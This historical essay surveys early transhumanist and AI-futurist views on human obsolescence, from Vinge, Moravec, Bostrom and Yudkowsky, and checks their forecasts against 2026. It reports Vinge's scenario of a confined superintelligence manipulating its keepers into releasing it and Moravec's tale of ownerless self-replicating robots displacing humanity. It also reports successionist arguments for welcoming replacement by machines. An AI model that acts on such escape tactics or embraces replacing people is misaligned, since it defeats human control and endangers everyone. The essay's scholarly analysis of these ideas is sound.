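# Views on Human Obsolescence in Early Transhumanist and AI-Futurist Debate

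## What did these writers mean by human obsolescence?

Human obsolescence is the condition in which biological humans are no longer needed to keep civilisation going, or can no longer direct it. Humans could become obsolete without dying out. Between the late 1980s and the mid-2000s, a small number of roboticists, philosophers, programmers and science-fiction writers, most of them in the United States, expected this to happen within decades, but they disagreed about whether it would be good. Many were transhumanists, people who think humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits.

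Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, made one of the best-known forecasts at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, a point beyond which human models of the future stop working. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled John von Neumann speaking of a coming "singularity" in human affairs, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect essential to the idea.

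Such an intellect is usually called a superintelligence. In *What is Transhumanism?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined it as any artificial intelligence able to outclass the best human brains in practically every discipline, including scientific creativity and social skills. Vinge thought that computers might become superintelligent, but that large networks together with their users might too, as could people through close links to machines or biological improvement. A superintelligence could therefore be an altered human in Vinge's account but not under Bostrom's 1998 definition, and much of the later disagreement about who becomes obsolete stems from this difference.

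### Four things the word covered

The end of the human era could mean that human labour loses its value, that humans lose control of events, that people stop being biological but survive as persons, or that the species dies out and machines continue. All four meanings appear in Vinge's essay, and writers who seemed to agree often meant different ones.

Vinge expected automation to move into higher and higher level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a steadily smaller elite, and he treated this as a sign that the Singularity was near. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, also expected robots to take over human work. When the critic Mark Dery asked him in 1993 about the social and economic implications of his robots, Moravec called these implications "largely irrelevant", because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel (2000), in *The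 Extropian Creed*, reported this exchange and added that Moravec was playing devil's advocate. The sociologist James Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, took the remark from Goertzel, so his essay is not independent evidence of it.

Control is a separate question, since people could lose every job and still own and command the machines. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced molecular nanotechnology to a wide public, agreed with Vinge that superhuman intelligence was coming soon and that it threatened the human status quo. But by Vinge's account, Drexler thought people could stay in charge by holding such machines within rules or physical barriers, and could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement impractical. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to masters who think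 a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who within a few such years would surely think of some "helpful advice" that also happened to open the door. The argument assumes that the prisoner wants to leave. Vinge also doubted rules built into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine plainly less able than unrestricted versions, which competition would favour.

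The hope of leaving biology behind rested mainly on uploading, or copying the structure of a human mind into a computer so that it runs there. One would scan a brain in very fine detail, work out from the scan how its neurons connect and behave, and run the resulting network as a program. For *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story in the British newspaper the *Observer*, McClellan (1995) met people in Los Angeles who were already planning for this. One of them imagined several copies of himself in several bodies, at least one of them female. Max More, the philosopher at the centre of the group, told McClellan that uploading was not about getting rid of the body. People would want new bodies, with their brains "replaced with something more effective". On this view, humans would be obsolete only in their biological form, and no one would have to die.

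Bostrom also listed uploading among the prospects, but he made it depend on "certain philosophical assumptions about the nature of consciousness and personal identity". If those assumptions are false, the program would run but the person would no longer exist, and what More described as survival would be replacement.

Bostrom added that uploading would probably require mature molecular nanotechnology. Drexler had proposed this method of manufacturing, in which programmable machines called assemblers put individual atoms or molecules in place. Given a specification and a supply of atoms and energy, an assembler could build almost any chemically possible object, including more assemblers. Living cells are evidence that a limited form of this works. Bostrom thought the first assembler would be very hard to build but might come in the first few decades of the twenty-first century. He also thought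 that a terrorist group that acquired nanotechnology before anyone had built adequate defences could threaten everyone's existence.

That last fear is very different from Moravec's expectation, though the two are easily confused. Moravec told Dery that what matters in the long run is "what's left over", and he expected the robots to remain. Bostrom's heading was the extinction of intelligent life, which would leave no one, human or machine. Vinge also allowed for physical extinction but doubted that it was the scariest possibility. He could imagine a posthuman world, run by beings far beyond any present human, that still had niches for minds of roughly human ability. Some of these minds might only process signals, and they might be the nearest thing left to people.

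The participants noticed that they were talking past one another. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to limit a discussion on the Extropians mailing list, the movement's main online forum, to Vinge's concept of the Singularity. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) records the exchange. Hanson complained that lots of people saw "big fast change coming" but that few agreed on what the change was or why they expected it. Vinge, whose reply Hanson forwarded to the list, reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some time, and that once it existed, progress would be qualitatively less understandable. He left the form of the posthuman world open. Hanson conceded defeat, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

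Vinge did not mention work, control or survival in either claim, which helps to explain how people with such different expectations could accept both. The claims were also broad enough for Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, to argue in the same discussion that the Singularity had in one sense already happened, because firms and markets produced things no single mind could grasp. Hal Finney, a programmer, questioned the claim that posthumans must be beyond human understanding. He pointed out that a butterfly knows nothing of human society, yet does well enough by treating people as large animals to avoid.

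The numbers from the period are loose in the same way. Hughes reported a poll from early 2002 in which list participants said when they expected the next breakthrough or shake-up that would "radically reshape the future of humanity". The average answer was 2017, and 21% expected no such event. But some respondents had computing or AI in mind, others a medical breakthrough and others nanotechnology. The average therefore combines dates for different events, several of which would leave humans in charge, so it is not a forecast of obsolescence.

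### Precursors and participants

These ideas were older than the movement. In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, applied Darwin's theory to machinery in a letter to a local newspaper. He wrote that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal described how humans might become the successors themselves. They would replace the body part by part until little but the brain remained, and then link brains together. He also foresaw a split in the species, with unaltered people living on Earth in a kind of zoo, managed so well that they would not notice it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, since design is itself an intellectual activity,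 and that those machines could design still better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and said the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge adopted the idea of an intelligence explosion but rejected Good's condition, writing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

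The people who carried these ideas into the 1990s had quite different occupations. According to his page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge first wrote about the Singularity in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) described a "genetic takeover" in which machines would succeed biological life. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, gave the movement some credibility by delivering the keynote speech at its second conference in June 1995. That year McClellan named Hanson as chief among its thinkers, citing his work on what would follow if uploading became real. Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce in 1998, partly to give transhumanism a more academic footing. By 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, largely self-taught and barely out of his teens, was promoting "seed AI", a program of modest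 intelligence that would rewrite its own code to become smarter. He helped to found the Singularity Institute that year to build one.

Three other writers, from outside the mailing list, reached a wider public. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a merger of humans and machines in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, replied with alarm in an April 2000 *Wired* article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, who had spent the 1990s in Japan trying to build artificial brains, predicted a war between people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to stop them.

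### The Extropians and their mailing list

Much of the argument took place among the Extropians, the transhumanist group that formed around More and his magazine *Extropy*, whose name was coined to mean the opposite of entropy. More and a fellow student who wrote as T. O. Morrow published the first issue in the late summer of 1988; Goertzel says there were 50 copies. The mailing list followed in 1991, the Extropy Institute in 1992 and the first conference in 1994, where Moravec gave the keynote address on how robots would inevitably supersede humans. More's own statement of doctrine, *The Extropian Principles* (1998), was much more optimistic and presented Extropianism as a form of transhumanism concerned with human well-being. Goertzel thought the contradiction between More's benevolence and Moravec's indifference was both the movement's main weakness and a source of its energy.

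The community was small. McClellan counted about 360 paid-up members in March 1995 and another 500 people checking the list, with the institute "just scraping by" in an upstairs room of More's apartment. Hughes's 2002 figure of thousands of subscribers covers a decade and includes the regional and topical offshoots. Traffic on the list varied widely. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* (Wilson, 1994) reproduces the list's own count of 24 messages from 21 people during a quiet spell around the end of May 1994. According to *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a recent post on the forum LessWrong, the surviving archive of the original list holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. That averages around 45 messages a day.

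Extropian politics were mostly libertarian. The reading list in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* includes Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for replacing the state with markets, alongside the books by Drexler and Moravec. Max More told McClellan that private ownership of the air and the oceans would reduce pollution. In the 2002 poll, 56% of respondents chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance" as their politics, more than 80% were male, and more than half were under 30. Hughes, who reported these figures, was not a neutral observer, since he wanted transhumanism to become more democratic, but his description of the Extropians agrees with their own. These politics had some bearing on obsolescence. Hughes argued that the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action, and that the Extropian's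 best protection was to stay at the forefront of technology as an individual.

Posts to the list did not necessarily express Extropian beliefs, however. More (1998), in *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, opened the main list to members, outsiders and "anti-Extropian alike", and moved discussion among members who shared the basic values to a separate list. Nor did speaking at a conference make someone an adherent. *a double feature on the extropians*, a much later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts Minsky and Drexler among the prominent members, but it uses "member" more loosely than More did in counting 360 paid-up members.

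### What kinds of evidence survive

Books and essays are the best evidence of what a writer was prepared to defend in public at a given date, but they reveal less about how the writer reached those views or what he said to friends. In 1998 Hanson remarked that Drexler had written extensively on nanotechnology but had never, to Hanson's knowledge, publicly defended the dramatic opinions about its timing that he expressed in private.

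Archived posts fill some of that gap because they show people answering objections and changing their minds within days, but they start late. In August 1996, More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, told a subscriber that the list's first five years had no archive and that the current one was a couple of weeks old. The early list had been for paying members, who were forbidden to pass posts on. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss of those years to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, replied the same day that he had practically everything since 1991 or 1992. More's two statements are consistent if the first was about a public archive and the second about a private one. Either way, claims about what the list as a whole believed before mid-1996 rest mainly on the magazine, journalists and memory. In remarks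 from 2006 that CryptoCoinsNews later quoted, Finney blamed a policy of "quasi-secrecy" for the loss of much of the early discussion.

Memoirs are useful for learning who took part in the movement and how people later understood it, but they are less reliable about what it caused. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More recalled Bostrom and Yudkowsky as participants, and the archive confirms this for at least Yudkowsky. He also wrote there that Finney and several other Extropians created Bitcoin. Bitcoin's inventor used a pseudonym, and nobody has established who it was. The Effective Altruism Forum post names Finney and two other Extropians only as likely candidates.

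## Why did they expect machines to overtake biological humans?

Moravec gave two arguments for expecting machines to overtake people: one from evolution, which had no exact date, and one from the falling price of computers, which was mostly about dates. Good and Vinge made a third argument, that machines able to design better machines would set off runaway improvement. In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, combined the price of computers with this runaway improvement in a six-line calculation and got the year 2025.

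### Evolution without genes

In *Mind Children*, Moravec argued that genes define most organisms almost completely, but that humans also depend on culture, meaning the growing stock of information that people keep outside their genes, in brains, libraries and above all computers. Culture changes faster than genes do, and printing and later inventions have sped it up further. It still needs human bodies, because people have to learn it, use it and pass it on. But machines do more of this work every year. He expected them eventually to have enough knowledge to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Human DNA would then "find itself out of a job", because culture could pass directly from one generation of machines to the next.

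Moravec called the shift from humans to machines a genetic takeover, a phrase he used in the subtitle of *Human Culture* (1989), a paper he wrote for a 1987 workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos. The phrase comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested that clay crystals were the first things on Earth to evolve, and that organic molecules began as an accessory to them but eventually no longer needed the clay. In Moravec's analogy, people are the clay and machines are the organic molecules. An article in the Dutch arts magazine Mediamatic complained that nothing in the details of his argument made his grand ideas any likelier than the alternatives. That criticism is fair for the clay analogy, because nobody has shown that life began this way, and one takeover billions of years ago would not make another one likely. Vinge cited the same theory in support of a different prospect,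 in which people enhance themselves and the new kind of life grows out of the old.

Without the analogy, the argument still shows that culture could do without humans once machines can look after themselves, but not that it will, since people might go on owning machines that no longer needed them. Moravec's claim that DNA would lose an "evolutionary race" assumes that people and machines will compete. Vinge argued that nobody would halt automation because every advance brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. His argument depends on rivalry among humans, so it would hold even if the machines had no ambitions.

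In 1988 Moravec allowed a century for machines to become as complex as people. His nearer dates came from hardware.

### How much computing is a brain worth?

When Moravec was a student in the early 1970s, his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held that computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. McCarthy thought only the theory was missing, and joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. But Moravec worked on computer vision, and his laboratory's machine could not manage even simple stereo vision in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled then trying to estimate how far short the hardware fell. He first compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got a figure of about a trillion (10¹²) operations a second. AI researchers had machines that did a million, so the estimate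 struck them as horribly pessimistic.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) based his later estimate on the retina, a part of the brain whose function researchers understand fairly well. The retina detects edges and motion. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each carrying signals from one patch of the image, and it processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching a human mind would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

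The rest of the estimate is scaling up from the retina, and the result depends heavily on the method. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and got 10¹³. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) started from synapses, the connections between neurons. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and about 100 signals a second at 5 bits a signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷. He treated this as an upper bound because large groups of neurons often seem to fire together and do the same work.

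Moravec conceded that his figure of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron was probably too low to simulate a real neuron. It applies to very efficient programs that reproduce what clusters of about a thousand neurons do together. Writing such programs requires knowing what the clusters compute, and Bostrom admitted that nobody yet knew enough about the cortex. The low estimate therefore reduces the hardware needed by a factor of a thousand, but it depends on much of the theory that McCarthy had said was missing.

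Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), about 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two about evenly matched. But there is no independent evidence for that fraction, and if Moravec's estimate had been ten times higher, 1/300 would have seemed just as plausible.

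He then estimated when this much computing would be cheap. The computing power that a given sum could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and, it seemed, every 12 months in the late 1990s. He concluded that 100 million MIPS would arrive "in home computers before 2030". He expected supercomputers to reach that level much sooner, but doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human when humans were so plentiful.

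Moravec explained AI's poor record the same way. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers kept moving to cheaper machines, so a typical program had about 1 MIPS throughout, barely insect-level on his scale. He expected much faster progress now that the power available to each program was doubling every year.

Moravec's forecast moved later between 1978 and 1988. In the 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he thought that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". He later said this had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which never came. In *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power for this before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. In an extract from his next book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*,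 he called this change "rescheduled", although he misremembered the price as $10,000. The date stopped moving later after 1988. He raised his estimate of the required power tenfold in the 1990s, but prices were falling faster than before, which roughly offset the increase.

### Machines that improve machines

Vinge took his date from the same hardware trend, but he had a different reason for expecting a sudden break. He wrote that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, because they have to try things out in the world. Humans can try things out in their heads, which for many problems is thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such mental simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left the lower animals. These machines could also work on building still more intelligent machines, so each step should come sooner than the last.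 Good had already described this process as an intelligence explosion, and Vinge added an explanation of where its speed comes from.

The account works best for problems that can be solved by thinking alone. A simulation contains only what its maker already knows, and a new drug or chip still has to go through tests that faster thinking can't shorten. Vinge was also cautious about software. He expected "lots of false starts", and thought that self-aware machines would appear only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. If he was right, the year in which computer hardware matches the brain is the earliest plausible date for human-level AI, which could arrive much later.

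Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. At a workshop on thinking machines in August 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec that computer hardware would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more computation than most people believed, in which case computers could be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If so, Vinge wrote, there might never be a Singularity. Instead, hardware improvement would start to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement needed.

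In the September 1998 list discussion that Finney and colleagues preserve, Vinge ranked his scenarios by likelihood. The most likely was a very rapid takeoff in finely distributed computer systems. The second was that no Singularity would happen, because people would never get beyond the software engineering of the time and would fail to manage complexity.

### The calculation of November 1996

On 28 November 1996, Yudkowsky wrote a letter titled *Nanotechnology* (1996), now in the Extropians archive, to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*. He told them that human history would end in less than thirty years. A "Quick Intro To The Singularity" gave the reasons.

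Yudkowsky put the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and the computers of 1996 at 10¹², which is 100,000 times slower. Closing that gap takes about 16.6 doublings, or 25 years at 18 months each, which gives a date of late 2021. So far this is Moravec's method with a larger figure for the brain.

Then the feedback begins. Yudkowsky assumed that computers double in power every eighteen *subjective* months, meaning eighteen months as experienced by whoever does the research. While humans do it, these are ordinary months. Once machines do it, every doubling of their speed halves the calendar time they need for the next one. The doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on:

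18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 ÷ (1 − ½) = 36 months

In this argument, each doubling of computing power takes less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into the three years ending in 2024, and computing power "goes to infinity" at the end of that year. Yudkowsky gave the date as approximately 2025.

The estimate for the brain matters less than one might expect, because the date depends only on its logarithm. With Moravec's 10¹⁴ the gap shrinks to a factor of 100, or 6.6 doublings, and the date moves from about 2025 to about 2010. The doubling time matters too, both before parity and after it. Starting from the same day in 1996, the method gives these years:

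| Operations a second in a human brain | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Moravec, 1988) | 2002 | 2005 | 2008 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 1998) | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 |
| 10¹⁷ (Yudkowsky, 1996) | 2016 | 2025 | 2034 |

To get from these numbers to infinity, the calculation relies on premises given without argument. One is that a computer as powerful as a brain would immediately be as good as a human researcher. If the software took another twenty years to develop, the Singularity would be delayed by twenty years too.

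It also assumes that only the speed of research limits progress in computing. Suppose that 6 of the 18 months go on building factories and testing chips, which faster thinking does not shorten. Successive doublings would then take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, approaching 6. Computing power would eventually double three times as often as before, but it would never become infinite.

Finally, each doubling must take the same amount of research as the one before. If each took 50% more, the three years would become six. If each took twice as much, the added research would cancel out the machines' extra speed, and computer speed would keep doubling every 18 months.

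Yudkowsky did not defend the arithmetic, and in the same letter he called his arguments "actually totally implausible". He considered them too optimistic, because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world after four days, and too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think. He evidently expected intelligence to find ways round the limits that stop bacteria. In 2008, during a debate with Hanson, he returned to the link between computers and chip design in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He asked how much Intel's engineers would slow down if they had only the computers of 1998, and he rejected the idea that their progress would fall back to anything like its 1998 level. Computers seemed to have a modest effect as tools, but the 1996 calculation was about computers that replace the engineers, and Intel's case provides no evidence about that.

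### The objections of 1998

Some of the best criticism of Vinge's forecast came from within the movement. Max More, unlike most people who rejected the forecast, did not doubt that machines would reach human level. As quoted in Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he questioned whether human-level AI would lead immediately to something drastically superintelligent. He pointed out that many human-level minds already exist, and that cognitive scientists have not managed to use theirs to reach a higher level. A very fast thinker would still have to wait for experiments and work with slower people and firms. He expected change to speed up over years or decades, with no sudden break.

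Hanson's doubts were economic. He saw no simple link between the speed of thought and the speed of growth, because progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. People also tend to make the easy improvements first. Hanson argued that engineers with computers are in effect cleverer than their predecessors, but that their design problems have become harder and Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) has not accelerated. Moravec's figures, however, show the doubling time shrinking from two years to one as firms automated more of the design work.

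Finney replied to Hanson on the list that the total power of computers would overtake that of human brains within a few decades. If computers also had methods as good as people's, he added, problem-solving ability might grow thousands and then millions of times. Hanson granted that this was a plausible way to think about growth, but said that it implied a doubling perhaps every two years and that he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge.

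An economy that doubled every two years would grow by 41% a year, compared with about 3% for the world economy today. If machines did most of the work, human labour would soon be a very small part of that economy. Hanson had a good case against a runaway that takes weeks, but his two-year doubling time is compatible with people becoming economically obsolete within a few decades.

Yudkowsky considered More's objection the best of those raised, and most of his reply concerns the phrase "human-level". He argued that by the time AI matched humans at everything, it would be well ahead of them overall, because it would also have a computer's speed and accuracy. He imagined Kasparov and Deep Blue as a single mind that could wonder about a move and check a million positions in a fraction of a second. He also thought an AI that perceived program code as directly as people perceive shapes would be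 a much better programmer than the people who built it.

Yudkowsky described self-improvement as a loop in which a more intelligent AI makes its code more efficient, which in turn makes it more intelligent on the same hardware. If each gain leads to another half as large, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, and the AI gets stuck. Improvement continues until something else stops it if each gain leads to another at least as large. Yudkowsky called the start of this self-sustaining stage the Transcend Point. He expected AIs to get stuck before reaching it, when they could tidy up their own code but did not yet understand their overall design. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had hit a similar limit because it could not program new domains for itself.

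Some of what Yudkowsky wrote also supported More's position. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that minds in general tend to get stuck at this level. Algernon's Law, which Yudkowsky had announced in *Sites* (1996), seemed to support the same conclusion. It states that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. He answered that brains do not redesign themselves, so their history is weak evidence about a program that does. But he accepted that an AI with limited hardware might stay at human level for some years, ten at most. He also called his claim that an AI's last obstacle was understanding its own design "just a guess".

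Hanson, More and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much further improvement a given improvement makes possible, which nobody had measured. In a later paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky called this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and identified it as the key issue.

Chess provides some evidence. A post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy plots the strength of chess programs since the 1980s on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess skill. Ratings rose in a nearly straight line while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. This seems to count against Good's intelligence explosion, because exponential improvements in hardware and algorithms produced only steady gains in rating. However, the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against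 a fixed opponent by about ten, so a straight line in Elo means exponential growth in the odds. Whether the returns look poor depends on the scale, and nobody knows which scale is right for the ability to do research.

### The forecasts in October 2026

The hardware forecasts have mostly been accurate. In 2004 Moravec reported that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars, into a machine that exceeded 10¹³ operations a second. *Mind Children* had predicted such a machine for ten million dollars before 2010. Bostrom had expected the best supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ in 2005, and its Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018.

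Moravec's prediction for home computers was also close. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2022 for about $1,600 performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second, although graphics chips do simpler work than the general-purpose machines he had in mind. Kurzweil was less accurate. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match it by about 2020, but none did.

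Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power in the mid-2000s, but no machine then came near human ability. This counts heavily against any forecast that leaves no time for developing software. Moravec has a partial defence, since by the mid-1980s he had stopped expecting AI researchers to get supercomputers. But he underestimated how much money would go into AI hardware. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies plan to spend that sum this year, much of it on data centres for AI. Moravec did foresee how they would use such machines. In 1998 he described large computers "at the factory" that would learn from huge sets of examples, and whose results makers would then copy into many smaller machines.

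Several of the predicted dates have passed. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. The thirty years that Vinge allowed in March 1993 ended without greater-than-human intelligence, at least in the form of a machine better than people at practically everything. The infinite computing power that Yudkowsky projected for 2025 did not arrive. His prediction that human history would end in less than thirty years could still come true until 28 November 2026, but he would not defend it now, since he describes everything he produced in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete".

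Other forecasts are still open. Vinge's outer limit, 2030, has not passed. Bostrom's paper argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the century, and Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test, which requires passing for human in conversation, by 2029. AI has since improved very quickly. The research organisation METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. These are mostly software tasks with clear criteria for success, so the results do not show that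 a model could replace a researcher, let alone surpass everyone.

Forecasters disagree about when AI will reach general human ability. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 among experts for AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it arrives this century. The forecasting site Metaculus, in its list of AGI questions (July 2026), gave October 2032 for the first general AI system, under a different definition. Both dates fall after 2030, and both are for something less than Vinge's superhuman intelligence. For Vinge to be right, AI would have to advance faster than either group expects, which is possible given the progress of the last three years.

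The feedback that Good and Vinge described has partly begun, with people still involved. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) claims that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, claims to have an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks of a few days, while "people still set our research priorities". In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

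So far this looks closer to More's gradual acceleration than to Vinge's sudden break. But it does not refute Yudkowsky, who expected self-improvement to stall for a time before taking off, and no one has yet built a system that redesigns itself without human direction. Faster progress also does not by itself prove that the feedback is working, because spending on computers has risen steeply over the same years.

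Some of the predictions are too vague to judge right or wrong. Vinge also counted networks and enhanced people as possible forms of superhuman intelligence, and he thought that in 1993 a Ph.D. with a workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. His sign of failure is also hard to apply. Processor clock speeds leveled off in the mid-2000s, mainly because faster chips ran too hot, but total computing power kept growing because manufacturers used more processors in parallel.

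Moravec's genetic takeover has no firm date, but it has a clear test, which is whether machines can maintain and reproduce themselves without human help. Machines are a long way from passing it, since even the most capable AI systems run on chips from factories that people build, supply and repair.

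## Why did some writers welcome replacement by machines?

Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky expected machines to take over and welcomed the prospect. Hugo de Garis welcomed it too, but with much more dread. All three had spent years trying to build intelligent machines.

Between them, the writers who welcomed replacement argued that the machines would be humanity's descendants, that machine minds would matter more because they would be so much greater than human minds, that nothing about human DNA made it worth preserving for its own sake, and that nobody could stop the change, so people might as well embrace it. People whom critics call successionists make the same arguments today. They think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity.

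### Moravec's happy ending

In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile by the science-fiction writer Charles Platt, Moravec described how people would give way to machines. He expected robots to repair cars and clean bathrooms around 2010, learn from their mistakes by 2020, and plan ahead by 2030. By about 2040, they would do every job at least as well as people. A tax on fully automated companies would then fund a kind of pension for everyone, starting at birth.

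These companies would obey laws written into their programs. Platt objected that the same programs would make the companies compete, so they would look for loopholes. Moravec agreed that the arrangement was unstable. He thought designing the machines and the laws governing them would be "the most important thing humanity ever does".

In Moravec's story, people lose control through a bankruptcy. Companies move factories and dangerous research into space, where sunlight and minerals are plentiful and there are no regulations. Then one company fails, and its robots, which can build copies of themselves, keep operating without an owner. He called them "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". They compete for matter and energy, turn more and more of both into thinking machinery, and spread until they reach Earth. He did not expect humanity to last long after that, but he thought the takeover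 would be "swift and painless". He put the probability of his projection at 50 percent or more.

Moravec denied that replacement by robots would be a demise, because the robots would be "a continuation of us". He expected them to be curious about their origins and to have enough computing power to re-create past people easily in simulation. He also argued that an ice age, an incurable disease or a large comet would sooner or later destroy a species that didn't change. And he found the prospect of staying the same dull, describing it as "more millennia of the same old human soap opera".

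Moravec seems to have meant it when he told Mark Dery that people would be left behind like a rocket stage. Goertzel thought he was playing devil's advocate, but the *Wired* interview and Moravec's next book make that hard to believe. He wrote in *Robot* (1999) that people ought to give the machines every advantage and bow out when they could no longer contribute.

### Minsky's milder version

In his *Scientific American* essay *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) answered, "Yes, but they will be our children." Most of the essay is about how people could live longer and think better. He argued that bodies wear out in too many ways for medicine to repair them all, and that brains are slow. In the memory experiments he cited, nobody could learn more than about two bits a second for long. Someone who kept that up for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would learn about three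 billion bits, less than a compact disc holds.

Minsky therefore expected people to replace their organs and eventually, with nanotechnology, every part of their brains. In doing so, he wrote, "we'll be making ourselves into machines". So he saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace us, as though humans and machines were opposing sides. Some of our successors would be altered humans, and he called the others "mind-children", a phrase he borrowed from Moravec.

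Minsky did not describe what would happen to people who preferred to stay as they were, although he had reason to expect many of them. When he tried his ideas out on several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. His scientist friends, who had centuries' worth of problems they wanted to solve, mostly disagreed. He found the general public's resignation worrying and wondered whether people with so little to lose might be dangerous, but he did not ask whether they should have a say.

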